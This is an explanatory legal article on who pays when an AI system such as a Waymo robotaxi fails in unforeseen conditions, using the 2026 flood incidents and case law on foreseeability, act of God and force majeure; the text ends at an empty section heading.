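# Who pays when an AI system fails in unforeseen conditions: foreseeability, act of God and force majeure

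## What happens when an AI system meets conditions it was not built for, and who could be made to pay?

When an AI system fails in unforeseen conditions, private law decides who must bear the loss. Developers build AI systems from past data and test them on the situations they can collect or simulate. In use, the systems also meet other situations, and some of the resulting errors destroy property or injure someone. Courts faced a similar problem long before computers, when storms, floods and ice upset people's plans, and they dealt with it through three ideas: foreseeability, act of God and force majeure. Whether those ideas would divide an AI loss fairly is an open question. A flood in Texas in April 2026 involved most parts of this problem.

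### The San Antonio flood

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began a limited service in San Antonio in February 2026. On the night of 20 April, heavy rain flooded roads there, and an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo described what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a safety defect report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water then swept it away. Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* that the car washed into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt.

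The rain was unusual, but by that evening it was hardly a surprise. San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches, its third-wettest April day on record, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo had also dealt with flooding before. Another of its cars had been caught in high water in the same city about two weeks earlier. In Phoenix the previous September, cars carrying passengers got stuck in floodwater and had to be towed, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. On Christmas Day 2025, the company shut down its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*).

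Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles running the fifth and sixth generations of its automated driving system. It said that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form.

On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that limited where and when its cars may drive, using weather-related controls and altered maps to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. It did not change how the cars respond to water. Engineers call the conditions in which a manufacturer declares a vehicle fit to drive its "operational design domain"; "operating limits" is a plainer term that suits any AI system. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's reply of 11 May, records that the final remedy was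 still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report.

The narrower limits soon failed. On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, and an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. The company halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already closed, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, reported that another Waymo car, carrying a newspaper videographer in Atlanta that day, got stuck three times, once after driving into the water at normal speed, and that her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. Waymo pointed to the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm", wording similar to that of an act of God defence.

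During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, by contrast, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a rider whose car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Five days later it closed the Bay Area service again, this time before the weather arrived, citing storm forecasts, unusually high tides and official safety advice (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

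### Three kinds of failure

Engineers use the term "out-of-distribution failure" for an error a system makes when inputs or conditions are unlike those in its training and testing. The term covers cases that a court would want to distinguish, because they differ in what the developer knew beforehand and what the system detected at the time.

Sometimes nobody imagined the condition, so the developer wrote no test for it and gave the deployer no warning, and the system had no suitable response. This is what "unforeseeable" usually suggests, but it is surprisingly hard to find in Waymo's record. The nearest candidate is hypothetical. The Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to a street flooded by a burst water main, where weather controls would not help, and Waymo did not answer. Its engineers may still have considered burst mains. But a reporter thought of them within a day or so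 of the storm, so it would be awkward to argue later that no reasonable developer could have.

Other conditions are imagined but untested, at least in the form in which they arrive. On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and a car would occasionally ask for a confirmation check before going on. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Cars also froze and caused traffic jams. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) the company attributed the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage, which cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The likeliest reading is that its engineers had prepared for a dark junction and had never tried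 a whole city of them. The Atlanta flood looks similar. Waymo had planned for floods and for flood warnings, and had planned less well for a flood that came before the warning. (The company does say that official alerts are only one of the inputs it monitors.)

San Antonio belongs to neither group, because there the system detected the condition. The sensors picked up the water and the software classed it as possibly impassable, but the car drove in anyway, at a lower speed. A system has a category for water too deep to cross only because its developers gave it one or trained it to form one, so the category is good evidence that they foresaw the hazard. Their error was in how the car responded. Waymo could reply that a camera or laser sensor may not reveal how deep water is, and that a car that halts on a 40 mph road at night creates a danger of its own. The stalled car on Oak Street is a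 mild example of that danger. But Waymo would then be arguing that the design was reasonable, while conceding that somebody foresaw flooding.

Some failures are hard to classify. The Atlanta car that entered the water at normal speed may never have detected it, in which case the developer had foreseen the hazard but the detector missed it. A bystander could not tell these kinds of failure apart. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the logs and test records, which the developer holds. The public knows that the San Antonio car had detected the water because Waymo had to report a defect to a federal regulator. Most AI products have no similar reporting requirement.

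### The parties

Four parties matter when such a failure causes a loss. The developer designs, trains and supplies the AI system (European Union law calls it the "provider"). The deployer uses the system in a particular place or business. The victim is whoever suffers the harm, such as a passenger, a pedestrian or sometimes the deployer itself. The insurer has agreed to cover one of the others, and after paying a claim it can often recover the money from whoever was at fault. Insurers may be involved before a service launches, as with Waymo, which has announced that it is working with Allianz Partners on insurance and claims in Europe ahead of its planned services in London and Munich.

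In San Antonio, Waymo was both developer and deployer. It built the driving system, ran the service and owned all the recalled vehicles. Had the car struck somebody, Waymo would have been the one obvious defendant, and it could not have reduced its liability by blaming a separate operator. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber's app, so Uber might also face claims as the company that sold the ride, though Waymo still does the driving.

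The question of dividing liability between developer and deployer arises only where they are separate, as they usually are when a hospital buys diagnostic software or a factory buys a robot. Suppose, changing the San Antonio facts slightly, that a local courier firm had leased the car and its driving system from an independent developer, and that the floodwater had carried the car into a cyclist. The developer controlled how the software responds to deep water. The courier firm controlled whether the car went out on a night with two flash flood warnings, and it was in a better position to know which roads in its own city flood. Keeping cars in the depot, as Waymo did when it closed its San Francisco service on Christmas Day and before Thanksgiving, prevents them from driving into a flood, but it is expensive. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews in May, "You can't have a robotaxi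 service that can't function in inclement weather."

Each side could have prevented the injury, and each has a reason to say that the other should have.

### Three routes to compensation

The cyclist's broadest option is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, that this carelessness caused the harm, and that the harm is of a foreseeable kind that the law compensates. The cyclist can bring this claim against the courier for sending the car out and against the developer for releasing software that slowed down for deep water without stopping. Negligence is hard to prove, especially against the developer, because the claimant has to show what careful engineers would have done and needs the developer's own records to do so.

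A developer might point to its general safety record, and Waymo's is strong. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. That record is a good reason to allow such cars on the road but a much weaker defence to a claim about one flood, because a good average over all driving can include a bad response to a rare condition. The figures also cover only five metropolitan areas, which do not include San Antonio.

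Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. In its basic form it is strict, meaning that the claimant need not prove carelessness, though a few listed defences are usually available. The claimant must prove that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, that the defect was there when the product left the defendant's hands, and that it caused the harm. The cyclist's claim would be against the developer, since a courier firm that merely uses the car normally falls outside the rule. A recall notice like Waymo's would help the claim but would not settle it by itself. Liability is also less strict than it sounds, because many American courts judge a design by asking whether its risks were foreseeable and whether a safer alternative was available.

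Only people who have a contract can sue under it, which leaves out the cyclist. The claimant must prove a promise, a breach of it and a loss caused by the breach, but usually does not have to prove carelessness. The courier firm could sue the developer this way if the lease had promised a vehicle fit for wet roads, though much would depend on the exact wording. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a company blog post, lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions that its system handles, but not deep standing water. A developer who had put the same list into a supply contract would argue that it had promised a vehicle that could handle rain, not floods, and the courier firm would reply that rain tends to bring floods in San Antonio.

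Operating limits matter on all three routes. Waymo could redraw its limits within hours of the accident because it had no customer to answer to. A developer that tightens the limits for an outside deployer makes the product safer, but it also means that a deployer who drives into the next flood may be doing so against instructions.

### Three ways of saying that nobody could have known

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Act of God is a defence in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) and under some statutes. It applies when an unforeseeable and irresistible natural event was the sole cause of the loss. Force majeure excuses a party from performing a contract because of an event outside its control. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, it applies only as far as the contract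 provides.

All of them could come up in the courier's case. The developer could tell the cyclist that no reasonable engineer would have anticipated water on that road, and tell the courier that the flood was force majeure under the lease. The courier could tell the cyclist that it relied on a system whose weakness it could not have discovered, and that the storm caused the damage in any event. Each argument might be sincere, and a court that looked at one defendant at a time might find each persuasive. By default, the law leaves a loss where it falls until someone proves a reason to move it, so if both companies' defences succeed, the cyclist bears the loss.

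## When do courts accept that nature alone caused a loss?

The courier firm and the developer could both blame the flood by pleading act of God. Railways, dam owners, shipping companies and the owner of some ornamental lakes have tried this defence, and most failed. Faure, Liu and Wibisana (2015), in *Industrial accidents, natural disasters and 'act of God'*, reviewed mainly American decisions and found that a defendant must prove that the natural event was grave, that a reasonable person could not have foreseen it, and that it was the sole cause of the loss. Other commentators divide the same material into two or four requirements.

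Because the defendant must prove this defence, thin evidence or disagreement among experts should count against the defendant. The claimant still has to prove an ordinary case, including that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm.

### An exception to strict liability

The modern act of God defence developed as an exception to a strict rule. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule, stated in the court below, that a person who brings onto land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must normally pay for the damage if it gets out. Blackburn said the defendant could be excused by showing that the escape was the claimant's own fault or, "perhaps", an act of God.

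Eight years later, in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), the Court of Appeal turned the "perhaps" into a real defence. The defendant owned a chain of artificial lakes that had stood for many years without causing damage. On 18 June 1872, after exceptional rain, the lakes overflowed, the dams gave way and the water carried off the county's bridges downstream. The jury found no carelessness and found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood. According to Lord Justice Mellish, the jury also thought its effect "might have been prevented" if someone had anticipated it. The defendant still won because she had no reason to anticipate the flood.

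In 1917 the House of Lords heard a Scottish claim after similar weather and decided it the other way. Greenock's town council had put a stream into an underground culvert and raised the ground above it to make a park, which left the road as the lowest channel in the valley. It had also built a paddling pool at the mouth of the culvert, and its works blocked about half the water that would otherwise have gone down. In August 1912 water from a violent downpour ran along the road instead and damaged railway property. In the companion claim, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*, the retaining wall of a railway cutting collapsed.

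In the main case, *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway*, Lord Shaw accepted that the flood was extraordinarily violent and assumed that Scots and English law were the same on this point, but the council still lost. Its works had already caused trouble in 1909, whereas the lakes in *Nichols* had a long and harmless history. The council had also replaced a natural channel with one that carried less water. Cameron (2000), in *Strict liability and the rule in Caledonian Railway Co v Greenock Corporation*, treats Scots law's strict liability for altering a stream as an anomaly and asks whether the Greenock judgment, properly read, requires some fault after all.

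### The local record

The requirement that the event be severe rarely decides a case by itself. Judges ask how severe the event was for that place and season, which soon becomes a question of whether people there should have expected it. Under the usual American test, stated by the Missouri Supreme Court in *Kennedy v. Union Electric* (1948), an act of God is an event so extraordinary that the history of the locality "affords no reasonable warning" of it.

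The Nebraska Supreme Court (1907) had already shown how strict that test can be, in the Fairbury Brick Company's claim against a railway. When the railway crossed the valley of the Little Blue river in 1887, it left about 950 feet of openings for water. In 1895 it filled 350 to 400 feet of them with solid earth. High water washed out one of the new embankments in 1902, and the railway rebuilt it. In June 1903 the river rose, and the embankments held back the water, which flooded a brickyard upstream.

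Floods had reached practically the same height in 1869, 1875 and 1881. The railway's lawyers said that these were extraordinary events that a builder need not plan for. The Nebraska court replied that a flood that has come at irregular intervals is likely to come again. It took this principle from the Illinois Supreme Court's *Ohio & Mississippi Railway Co. v. Ramey* (1891), in which the judges reasoned that the natural conditions behind past rainfalls would continue. The railway also cited a Pennsylvania decision that a second and third extraordinary flood, following soon after the first, were if anything more surprising than the first. The Nebraska court observed that the Pennsylvania judge had not explained how often an extraordinary flood must recur before it becomes ordinary.

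Two California trial judges disagreed about whether the same storm was an act of God. In late November 1926, heavy rain washed some 7,000 cubic yards of sand and gravel into the open canal that carries Owens Valley water to Los Angeles. The canal overflowed and about 500 feet of it gave way. A chemical company and a railway each sued the city. One judge found that the city had been negligent, while the other, on practically the same evidence, found that an act of God, a cloudburst of unprecedented violence, had caused the break. Different appeal courts upheld the two rulings, so the state's highest court took both cases and decided them on the same day.

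In the first of the two judgments, *Inyo Chemical Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (1936), the Supreme Court of California examined government rain records from Independence, a town 30 miles to the north. On the wettest day of the storm, 2.51 inches fell there. Four days in the records were wetter, one of them in January 1914, soon after the city finished the canal. Because the city had studied the records, the court treated it as knowing what they contained. The city also argued that debris had never before filled the canal at that exact spot. The court rejected this argument because debris had filled other stretches several times.

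In *Southern Pacific Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (1936), the Supreme Court of California reasoned that an "expectable heavy rain" does not become an act of God merely because an unusual amount falls. The storm may have set a local record for volume, but the region was known for heavy rain. The city's experts had testified that its canal met standard engineering practice. The court was not persuaded, because a standard practice has to suit the ground where it is applied, and the city had run an open canal beneath a steep cone of loose sand. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might not be able to rely on having followed the industry's usual tests if those tests did not suit the conditions in which its system was used.

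The High Court of Australia reached a similar result in the same year. Rain heavier than any previously experienced in the area exposed the bad construction of a railway line. The railway commissioner had to pay because a reasonably prudent engineer would have provided for such rain.

Some courts have accepted the defence more readily. In the Kentucky case of *Greiner v Alfred Struck Co* (1914), the judges accepted act of God after a February rainstorm, although slightly more rain had fallen in ten hours on 4 July 1896 than in any 24 hours of the February storm. They treated the earlier rain as different because it was a local waterspout that fell on fairly dry soil. Its water had passed under nearby bridges without difficulty.

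The clearest success for a defendant is the Supreme Court of North Dakota's *Frank v. County of Mercer* (1971). On 24 June 1966, the official gauge near the Frank family's farm recorded 6.75 inches of rain in about three hours. According to a technical report, a once-in-a-hundred-years storm there would bring 3.15 inches in that time. Neighbours who had lived in the area for up to 60 years had never seen Coyote Creek higher. The Franks blamed a highway bridge and embankment that the state and county had built three years earlier, and they won at trial. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It had rejected a railway's act of God defence in 1916, but only 4.03 inches of rain fell in that case, over nine hours.

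The expert evidence in *Frank* was less decisive than the rainfall figure. The trial judge asked the state climatologist whether reasonable foresight would anticipate such rain, and he answered that "from a forecaster viewpoint" he would never forecast it. But a bridge engineer has to allow for whatever storms may come over several decades, including hundred-year storms that nobody would forecast for a particular afternoon. Even so, rain at more than twice the hundred-year figure is a strong case for an act of God on almost any test, except perhaps the Californian one. If heavy rain is foreseeable at any volume, the Mercer County storm was foreseeable too. The two courts differ over whether to describe the event broadly, as heavy rain in a place that gets heavy rain, or narrowly, as 6.75 inches in three hours.

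Courts apply the test objectively, asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have known, including what the available instruments would have shown. The defence therefore becomes harder to establish as instruments improve. A South Carolina court accepted an earthquake as an act of God in 1888, though the claimant had not contested the point. A century later, the legal writers Flatt and Kliner argued that seismic hazard maps and cheap earthquake-resistant construction had left little room for such a defence, according to Faure and colleagues. The National Law Review's *"Force of Nature" or Human Error?* (2015) describes claimants' lawyers making the same argument about storms, citing better forecasting and weather extremes that climate change may be making more common.

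### When a human act contributes

A storm that nobody could have foreseen is still no defence if the defendant helped to cause the loss. The best-known statement of this rule comes from a Kentucky case. Every year from 1921, the water company in Winchester fixed a row of 15-inch-high panels along the spillway of its reservoir to hold more water for the dry season. The panels washed out if the water rose over them. This happened five times between 1923 and 1927 and twice in the summer of 1928, when the released water tore out trees and stone fences and damaged the farms below.

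In *Winchester Water Works Company v. Holliday* (1931), the company argued that it had not been careless, since the panels had given way as intended. The court compared this to a man who sets a gun to fire at intervals and then refuses to pay when it shoots his neighbour's horse. It also quoted the rule in the legal encyclopedia *Corpus Juris* that when a loss results partly from human action, neglect or failure to act, "the whole occurrence is thereby humanized", and the defendant cannot call it an act of God.

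Read literally, the passage would remove the defence in most cases where a defendant needs it, because claimants rarely sue unless somebody has built something. *Nichols* would have been decided differently, because the defendant had collected the water that swept away the bridges. The Kentucky court did not need such a broad rule, because it based the company's liability on its deliberate choice to design a dam that would fail in the kind of rain it later blamed.

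American courts have not agreed on how much human involvement defeats an act of God defence. An Oklahoma court held in 1929 that a defendant is liable if its negligence combined with the act of God to produce the injury, which leaves a careful defendant with a defence. An Idaho court later spoke of "the entire exclusion of human agency". The difference would matter a great deal for an AI system such as a robotaxi that drives into a flood. The robotaxi has contributed to the accident, but under the Oklahoma wording its developer could still argue that nobody had been careless.

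*Frank* suggests how the rule works in practice. The bridge and embankment were human works, and the court considered, for the sake of argument, whether they had caused the flooding. An engineer testified for the state that the bridge could pass 3,000 cubic feet of water a second, well above the expected hundred-year flood, and that the creek had peaked at 9,000. In his opinion, the farm would have flooded even without the road. The family's expert conceded that he could not testify otherwise. The defence succeeded because the bridge and embankment had made no difference.

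In *Kennedy*, Union Electric could not show that nature alone caused the loss. Its Bagnell Dam, finished in 1931, created the Lake of the Ozarks. In May 1943 a flood at the village of Fairfield rose eight feet higher than any before it and left more than four feet of water in a store. The store's owners argued that the lake had slowed the rivers feeding it, so that silt filled the riverbeds and raised the flood level. They did not accuse the company of carelessness. Two farmers who had watched the Osage river since the flood of 1895 supported the owners. Defence experts said the silt had no effect and that the 1943 flow was 50% greater than in the largest earlier flood, in 1844.

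Nobody estimated how many feet of water the silt had added, but the Missouri Supreme Court upheld the $600 award. The water had to rise four feet above its old record to enter the store, and the jury could infer that the silt and the lake accounted for at least the last four of the eight feet. This was a generous inference from rough evidence. The case shows that under the sole-cause rule, a defendant whose works have altered a river can be liable even when the flood is unprecedented.

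A defendant whose fault combines with a natural event therefore tends to pay for the whole loss. Faure and colleagues found that courts require the defendant to prove how much of the loss each caused, and hold it liable for everything if it can't. Union Electric asked for a rehearing on this issue. The judges agreed that a defendant need not pay for damage that a foreseeable flood would have done without its obstruction. But the trial judge had told the jury to find for the company if the store would have flooded without the dam, so the judges saw no damage left to apportion.

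### Oil and hazardous waste

Congress wrote the act of God defence into three environmental laws that make polluters pay for cleanup without proof of carelessness: the Federal Water Pollution Control Act, the Oil Pollution Act and the hazardous-waste law known as CERCLA. The last two define an act of God as an unanticipated grave natural disaster, or another natural phenomenon of an "exceptional, inevitable, and irresistible character", whose effects due care or foresight could not have prevented. Congress intended this definition to be narrower than the traditional defence. One federal court said, for example, that a major hurricane might count as a traditional act of God but would not be exceptional in a place and season where people should expect hurricanes.

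None of the shipowners and waste handlers in the cases Faure and colleagues describe under these laws persuaded a court that nature alone caused the loss. In *Sabine Towing* (1981), a vessel on the Hudson struck something underwater and leaked oil while melting snow was swelling the river and filling it with debris. The owner sued the US government to recover the clean-up cost of $113,943.41. The court declined to treat the spring runoff, which comes every year, as a grave natural disaster.

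In *Liberian Poplar* (1992), the owner of a ship that had spilled oil in a storm argued that the storm had been poorly forecast and that the crew on watch could not have seen it coming. The court held that the owner should have anticipated the storm, whatever the crew actually expected, because there had been a forecast before it arrived and an indication of bad weather an hour ahead. By this reasoning, the flood that carried off Waymo's car in San Antonio would clearly count as foreseeable, because two flash flood warnings were already in effect. The Atlanta flood would be a harder case because the water came before the official alert, so the outcome would depend largely on what other weather information was available that afternoon.

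In *Apex Oil* (2002), the operator had full information about the flooded Mississippi but still sent barges of slurry oil down it behind a tug that lacked the power for the current. The court rejected the defence because the operator had anticipated the danger and because the flood was not the sole cause of the spill. Other judges refused to excuse the owner of a waste site whose pipes burst in an "unprecedented cold spell", and a manufacturer whose oily waste reached a river during Hurricane Gloria. The hurricane had only moved waste that the manufacturer had poured down a borehole into old mine workings.

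### Does the defence survive strict liability?

These statutes list act of God as a defence. The law is less settled where courts created the strict liability themselves. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, states that anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable even if an unexpectable force of nature causes the harm. A New Mexico court refused to follow it in *Trotter v. Callens* (1976) because it saw no sound reason in logic or policy to exclude the defence. Courts in Michigan and Massachusetts have also allowed the defence. The Institute's third *Restatement* does not settle the question.

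The legal scholar Denis Binder, whose view Faure and colleagues set out, argues that courts should ask only whether the harm was of the sort that led the law to impose strict liability. Water bursting from a reservoir causes that sort of harm, so it does not matter that nobody could foresee the storm. This fits the purpose of strict liability, which is to make those who carry on an activity liable for the harm it does even when nobody is at fault. The New Mexico court's version is more modest than it first appears, because it confined the defence to a natural cause that would have produced the injury independently of the defendant's actions. A claimant in that position would usually lose anyway for lack of causation. *Nichols* is the harder case for Binder, because the defendant's stored water did the damage and she still escaped liability.

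When governments negotiated the 1963 Vienna Convention on liability for nuclear accidents, they disagreed over whether a grave natural disaster should excuse a plant operator. The United States and the Philippines wanted to remove that excuse. Supporters said that whoever creates a risk should bear it, and that an operator can do more than the public to prevent harm. Japan replied that it was especially exposed to natural disasters and that liability insurers usually excluded them, so an operator would face such claims without insurance. The delegates left the choice to the law of the country where the plant stood.

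For AI systems, the more immediate question is product liability, which is strict at least in name. The National Law Review article describes act of God as a complete defence to product liability if the defendant can prove it. It adds that defendants usually cannot win on this ground before trial, because a jury has to decide what caused the harm, and that the defence fails if the defendant's negligence was a proximate cause. A developer in the courier's case might therefore find the defence more useful in settlement talks than at trial.

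### The Lapindo mudflow

An Indonesian court accepted a natural cause in a far more doubtful case. On 29 May 2006, hot mud began to erupt from a rice field in Sidoarjo, East Java, about 150 metres from an exploration well run by the gas company Lapindo Brantas. The mud buried villages and forced thousands of people to leave. By 2007 losses and expenses had reached 5.1 trillion rupiah, more than US$560 million.

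The two possible causes were an earthquake and the drilling. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake had struck Yogyakarta, roughly 280 kilometres away, on 27 May. On the same day, at a depth of 9,297 feet, the drillers lost the fluid that keeps a well under control. The next day, as they pulled out the drill, fluid from the surrounding rock surged into the hole and the equipment got stuck. Part of the hole had no steel casing.

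Walhi, an environmental organisation, sued the government and the drilling companies, claiming negligence and strict liability. The South Jakarta District Court asked whether the company's negligence or a natural phenomenon had caused the mudflow. One technical expert for Walhi blamed the missing casing, but four defence experts blamed the earthquake or a natural mud volcano, and the court agreed with them. It held that the government and Lapindo had a moral obligation to deal with the damage, and implied that they had met it. The Jakarta Court of Appeal upheld the decision, and the case went no further.

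Faure and colleagues criticise the court for not considering whether strict liability applied and for assuming that the company's conduct no longer mattered once nature was involved. They also say it seems to have been influenced by the number of experts on each side. Most of the geologists at a 2008 meeting in Cape Town thought drilling was the more likely trigger. Researchers had found that many earthquakes larger or closer than the Yogyakarta one had not caused an eruption at the site. According to one comparison, shaking from the Yogyakarta earthquake changed the underground stress there about as much as an adult's footstep would, while the drilling changed it about as much as ten to twenty elephants would.

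Geologists disagreed about the cause. Those who favoured the earthquake pointed out that the drill bit had not moved and that the well appeared intact two months later, and their opponents answered that neither fact ruled out an underground blowout. But under the American rules Lapindo should probably have lost even if the science remained unsettled. At least five other mud volcanoes were known nearby, and one of the company's own experts testified that they were common in the region, so it is hard to call this one unforeseeable. A leading proponent of the earthquake theory also admitted that drilling might have contributed, so the earthquake was not proved to be the sole cause, as those rules require.

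The District Court erred by asking whether negligence or nature caused the loss, without allowing that both could have. American courts have an established rule for losses with both causes, and it favours the victim.

### Who bears the loss

In the flood cases, the party that had built something in the water's path usually paid, and the polluters paid in every case described here. These cases are not a fair sample, because scholars pick cases to illustrate rules and settled claims leave no judgment, but the reasons for the results are consistent. Local records usually contained a warning, and where they did not, the defendant's own works had often made things worse.

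When the defence succeeds, the victim bears the whole loss. The Franks won damages at trial but ended with nothing. Walhi's lawsuit gave the people of Sidoarjo no enforceable right to compensation. Lapindo paid victims but insisted on treating the payments as land purchases, to avoid admitting that it had caused the mudflow.

These cases are also a limited guide to AI. The Nebraska railway, the city of Los Angeles and the two water and power companies built and ran their own works, so the courts only had to choose between one defendant and the victim. A court that refused the act of God defense to both the developer and the courier would have protected the cyclist, but it would still have to decide which company should pay.

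## When does extreme weather excuse a broken contract?

Suppose the courier firm pays the cyclist and then sues the developer under the lease for supplying a car that drove into deep water. The developer argues that the flood was force majeure. The law provides the act of God defence, but in England and the United States a force majeure defence depends on the wording of the lease.

The parties to a contract can agree on an excuse much wider than act of God. Force majeure clauses commonly cover strikes, wars, government orders and epidemics, and need not require that the event be the sole cause of the loss. The parties can also make the excuse narrower, for instance by leaving out floods. Their agreement has no effect on the cyclist, who did not sign it.

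### When the contract has no clause

In France, and in countries whose codes follow the French one, the excuse applies even if the contract never mentions it. Article 1218 of the French Civil Code defines force majeure as an event that prevents a party from performing and that the party could not control, could not reasonably have foreseen when it made the contract, and could not avoid by appropriate measures. A temporary obstacle normally suspends the duty to perform, and a permanent one ends the contract. Parties can usually agree on different terms.

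Common-law countries have narrower fallbacks. English courts end a contract for "frustration" if an event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. The main American fallback is impracticability. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller is not in breach if performance becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. The seller must tell its customers promptly and divide whatever it can still supply fairly among them. American courts apply a similar rule to services.

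Judges rarely grant this excuse. Under the Code's official commentary, higher cost alone does not excuse a seller, but a severe shortage caused by something like a war or a crop failure can. A seller who took on the risk in the contract cannot use the excuse. New York's common-law version for other contracts is stricter. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), a tenant who ran a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance that its lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse the tenant, partly because the parties could have foreseen the problem and dealt with it in the lease.

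### A clause, step by step

The North American Energy Standards Board, an industry body, publishes a standard contract that companies across the United States use to buy and sell natural gas. Judges have examined the contract's force majeure clause unusually closely since February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri froze wells and cut off power in Texas. National gas production fell by 21%, spot prices (prices for immediate delivery) soared, and buyers sued sellers who had not delivered. Most of these disputes settled, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

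Lawyers start with the events the clause lists. The gas form lists "weather related events affecting an entire geographic region", with frozen wells and pipes as an example. In New York, a clause excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance. Exclusions matter just as much. The gas form excludes economic hardship, and it excludes the loss of the seller's gas supply unless a listed event caused that loss. *Mieco, L.L.C. v. Pioneer Natural Resources USA, Incorporated* (Judge Duncan, 2024) describes a case about some Texas wind farms that could not generate power during the storm. The owners' contract had a similar exclusion for lost supply, with no exception for weather, and a New York court held them liable.

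The event must also be outside the party's reasonable control. Some contracts add that it must not result from the party's negligence.

The form excuses a failure only "to the extent" that force majeure caused it, so a storm that halves a seller's supply does not excuse the seller from delivering the other half. The party claiming the excuse has to prove that force majeure caused the failure. In *Point Energy v. MRC Permian* (2023), a Texas oil company had noted the wrong deadline for drilling a well and scheduled the work after the real one. Trouble at a different site then slowed its rig by about 30 hours. The Texas Supreme Court refused to let the company use that delay to save its lease, because the company had already planned to start too late.

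Even when a qualifying event caused the failure to perform, the party relying on it must still make reasonable efforts to overcome the problem. The UK Supreme Court set one limit on this duty in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024). Sanctions had made it difficult for a charterer to pay in US dollars, as the contract required, so it offered euros instead. The court held that the shipowner did not have to accept a form of payment the contract did not provide for. By the same logic, a deployer that leased one driving system would probably not have to accept a different one during an outage, unless the contract allowed substitutes.

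Finally, the party has to give notice. Pioneer, a gas producer, fell short on deliveries on 14 and 15 February 2021 and did not declare force majeure until around midnight on the 16th. The appeal judges thought the delay was harmless, because under the standard gas contract a notice takes effect from the start of the event. Other contracts excuse a party only if it gives prompt notice, so a seller can lose a good claim by being late.

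### Must the event be unforeseeable?

A developer can usually rely on a clause that lists floods, even though everybody knows that San Antonio floods. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over late aircraft, and the manufacturer blamed the government's priority for military orders during the Vietnam War. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the manufacturer could rely on an event that the contract specifically listed, whether or not it had been foreseeable.

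Courts are more likely to require that an event was unforeseeable when a party relies on a catch-all phrase. In *TEC Olmos v. ConocoPhillips* (2018), a company had promised to drill a test well by a set date. After the oil price fell and it lost its financing, it invoked the contract's general reference to any other cause beyond its reasonable control. A Texas appeal court held that such wording covers only unforeseeable events, and that changes in the oil market are foreseeable. One judge dissented, objecting that the majority had added a requirement the parties had not written. The Texas Supreme Court later insisted in *Point Energy* that judges apply each clause on its own terms, which gives the dissent some support, although that case concerned causation.

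Foreseeability can matter for technical breakdowns too. Judge Duncan mentions *Phibro Energy* (1989), in which electrical failures stopped a seller's plant. The New York federal court left for trial whether the failures were an "accident" under the force majeure clause and whether they had been foreseeable. An AI developer whose contract listed "accidents" or "system failures" could expect a similar argument.

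The parties can also write into the contract a requirement that the event be unexpected. Pioneer's contract covered only events "not anticipated" when the parties agreed the sale. That wording is arguably easier to satisfy than the act of God test, because a company may fail to anticipate something that a reasonable one would have foreseen. A hard freeze had shut down Texas gas wells in February 2011, which would have weakened an act of God defence based on the local weather record. Nobody in the Pioneer appeal disputed that the storm was one of the weather events the contract listed.

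### A producer with frozen wells

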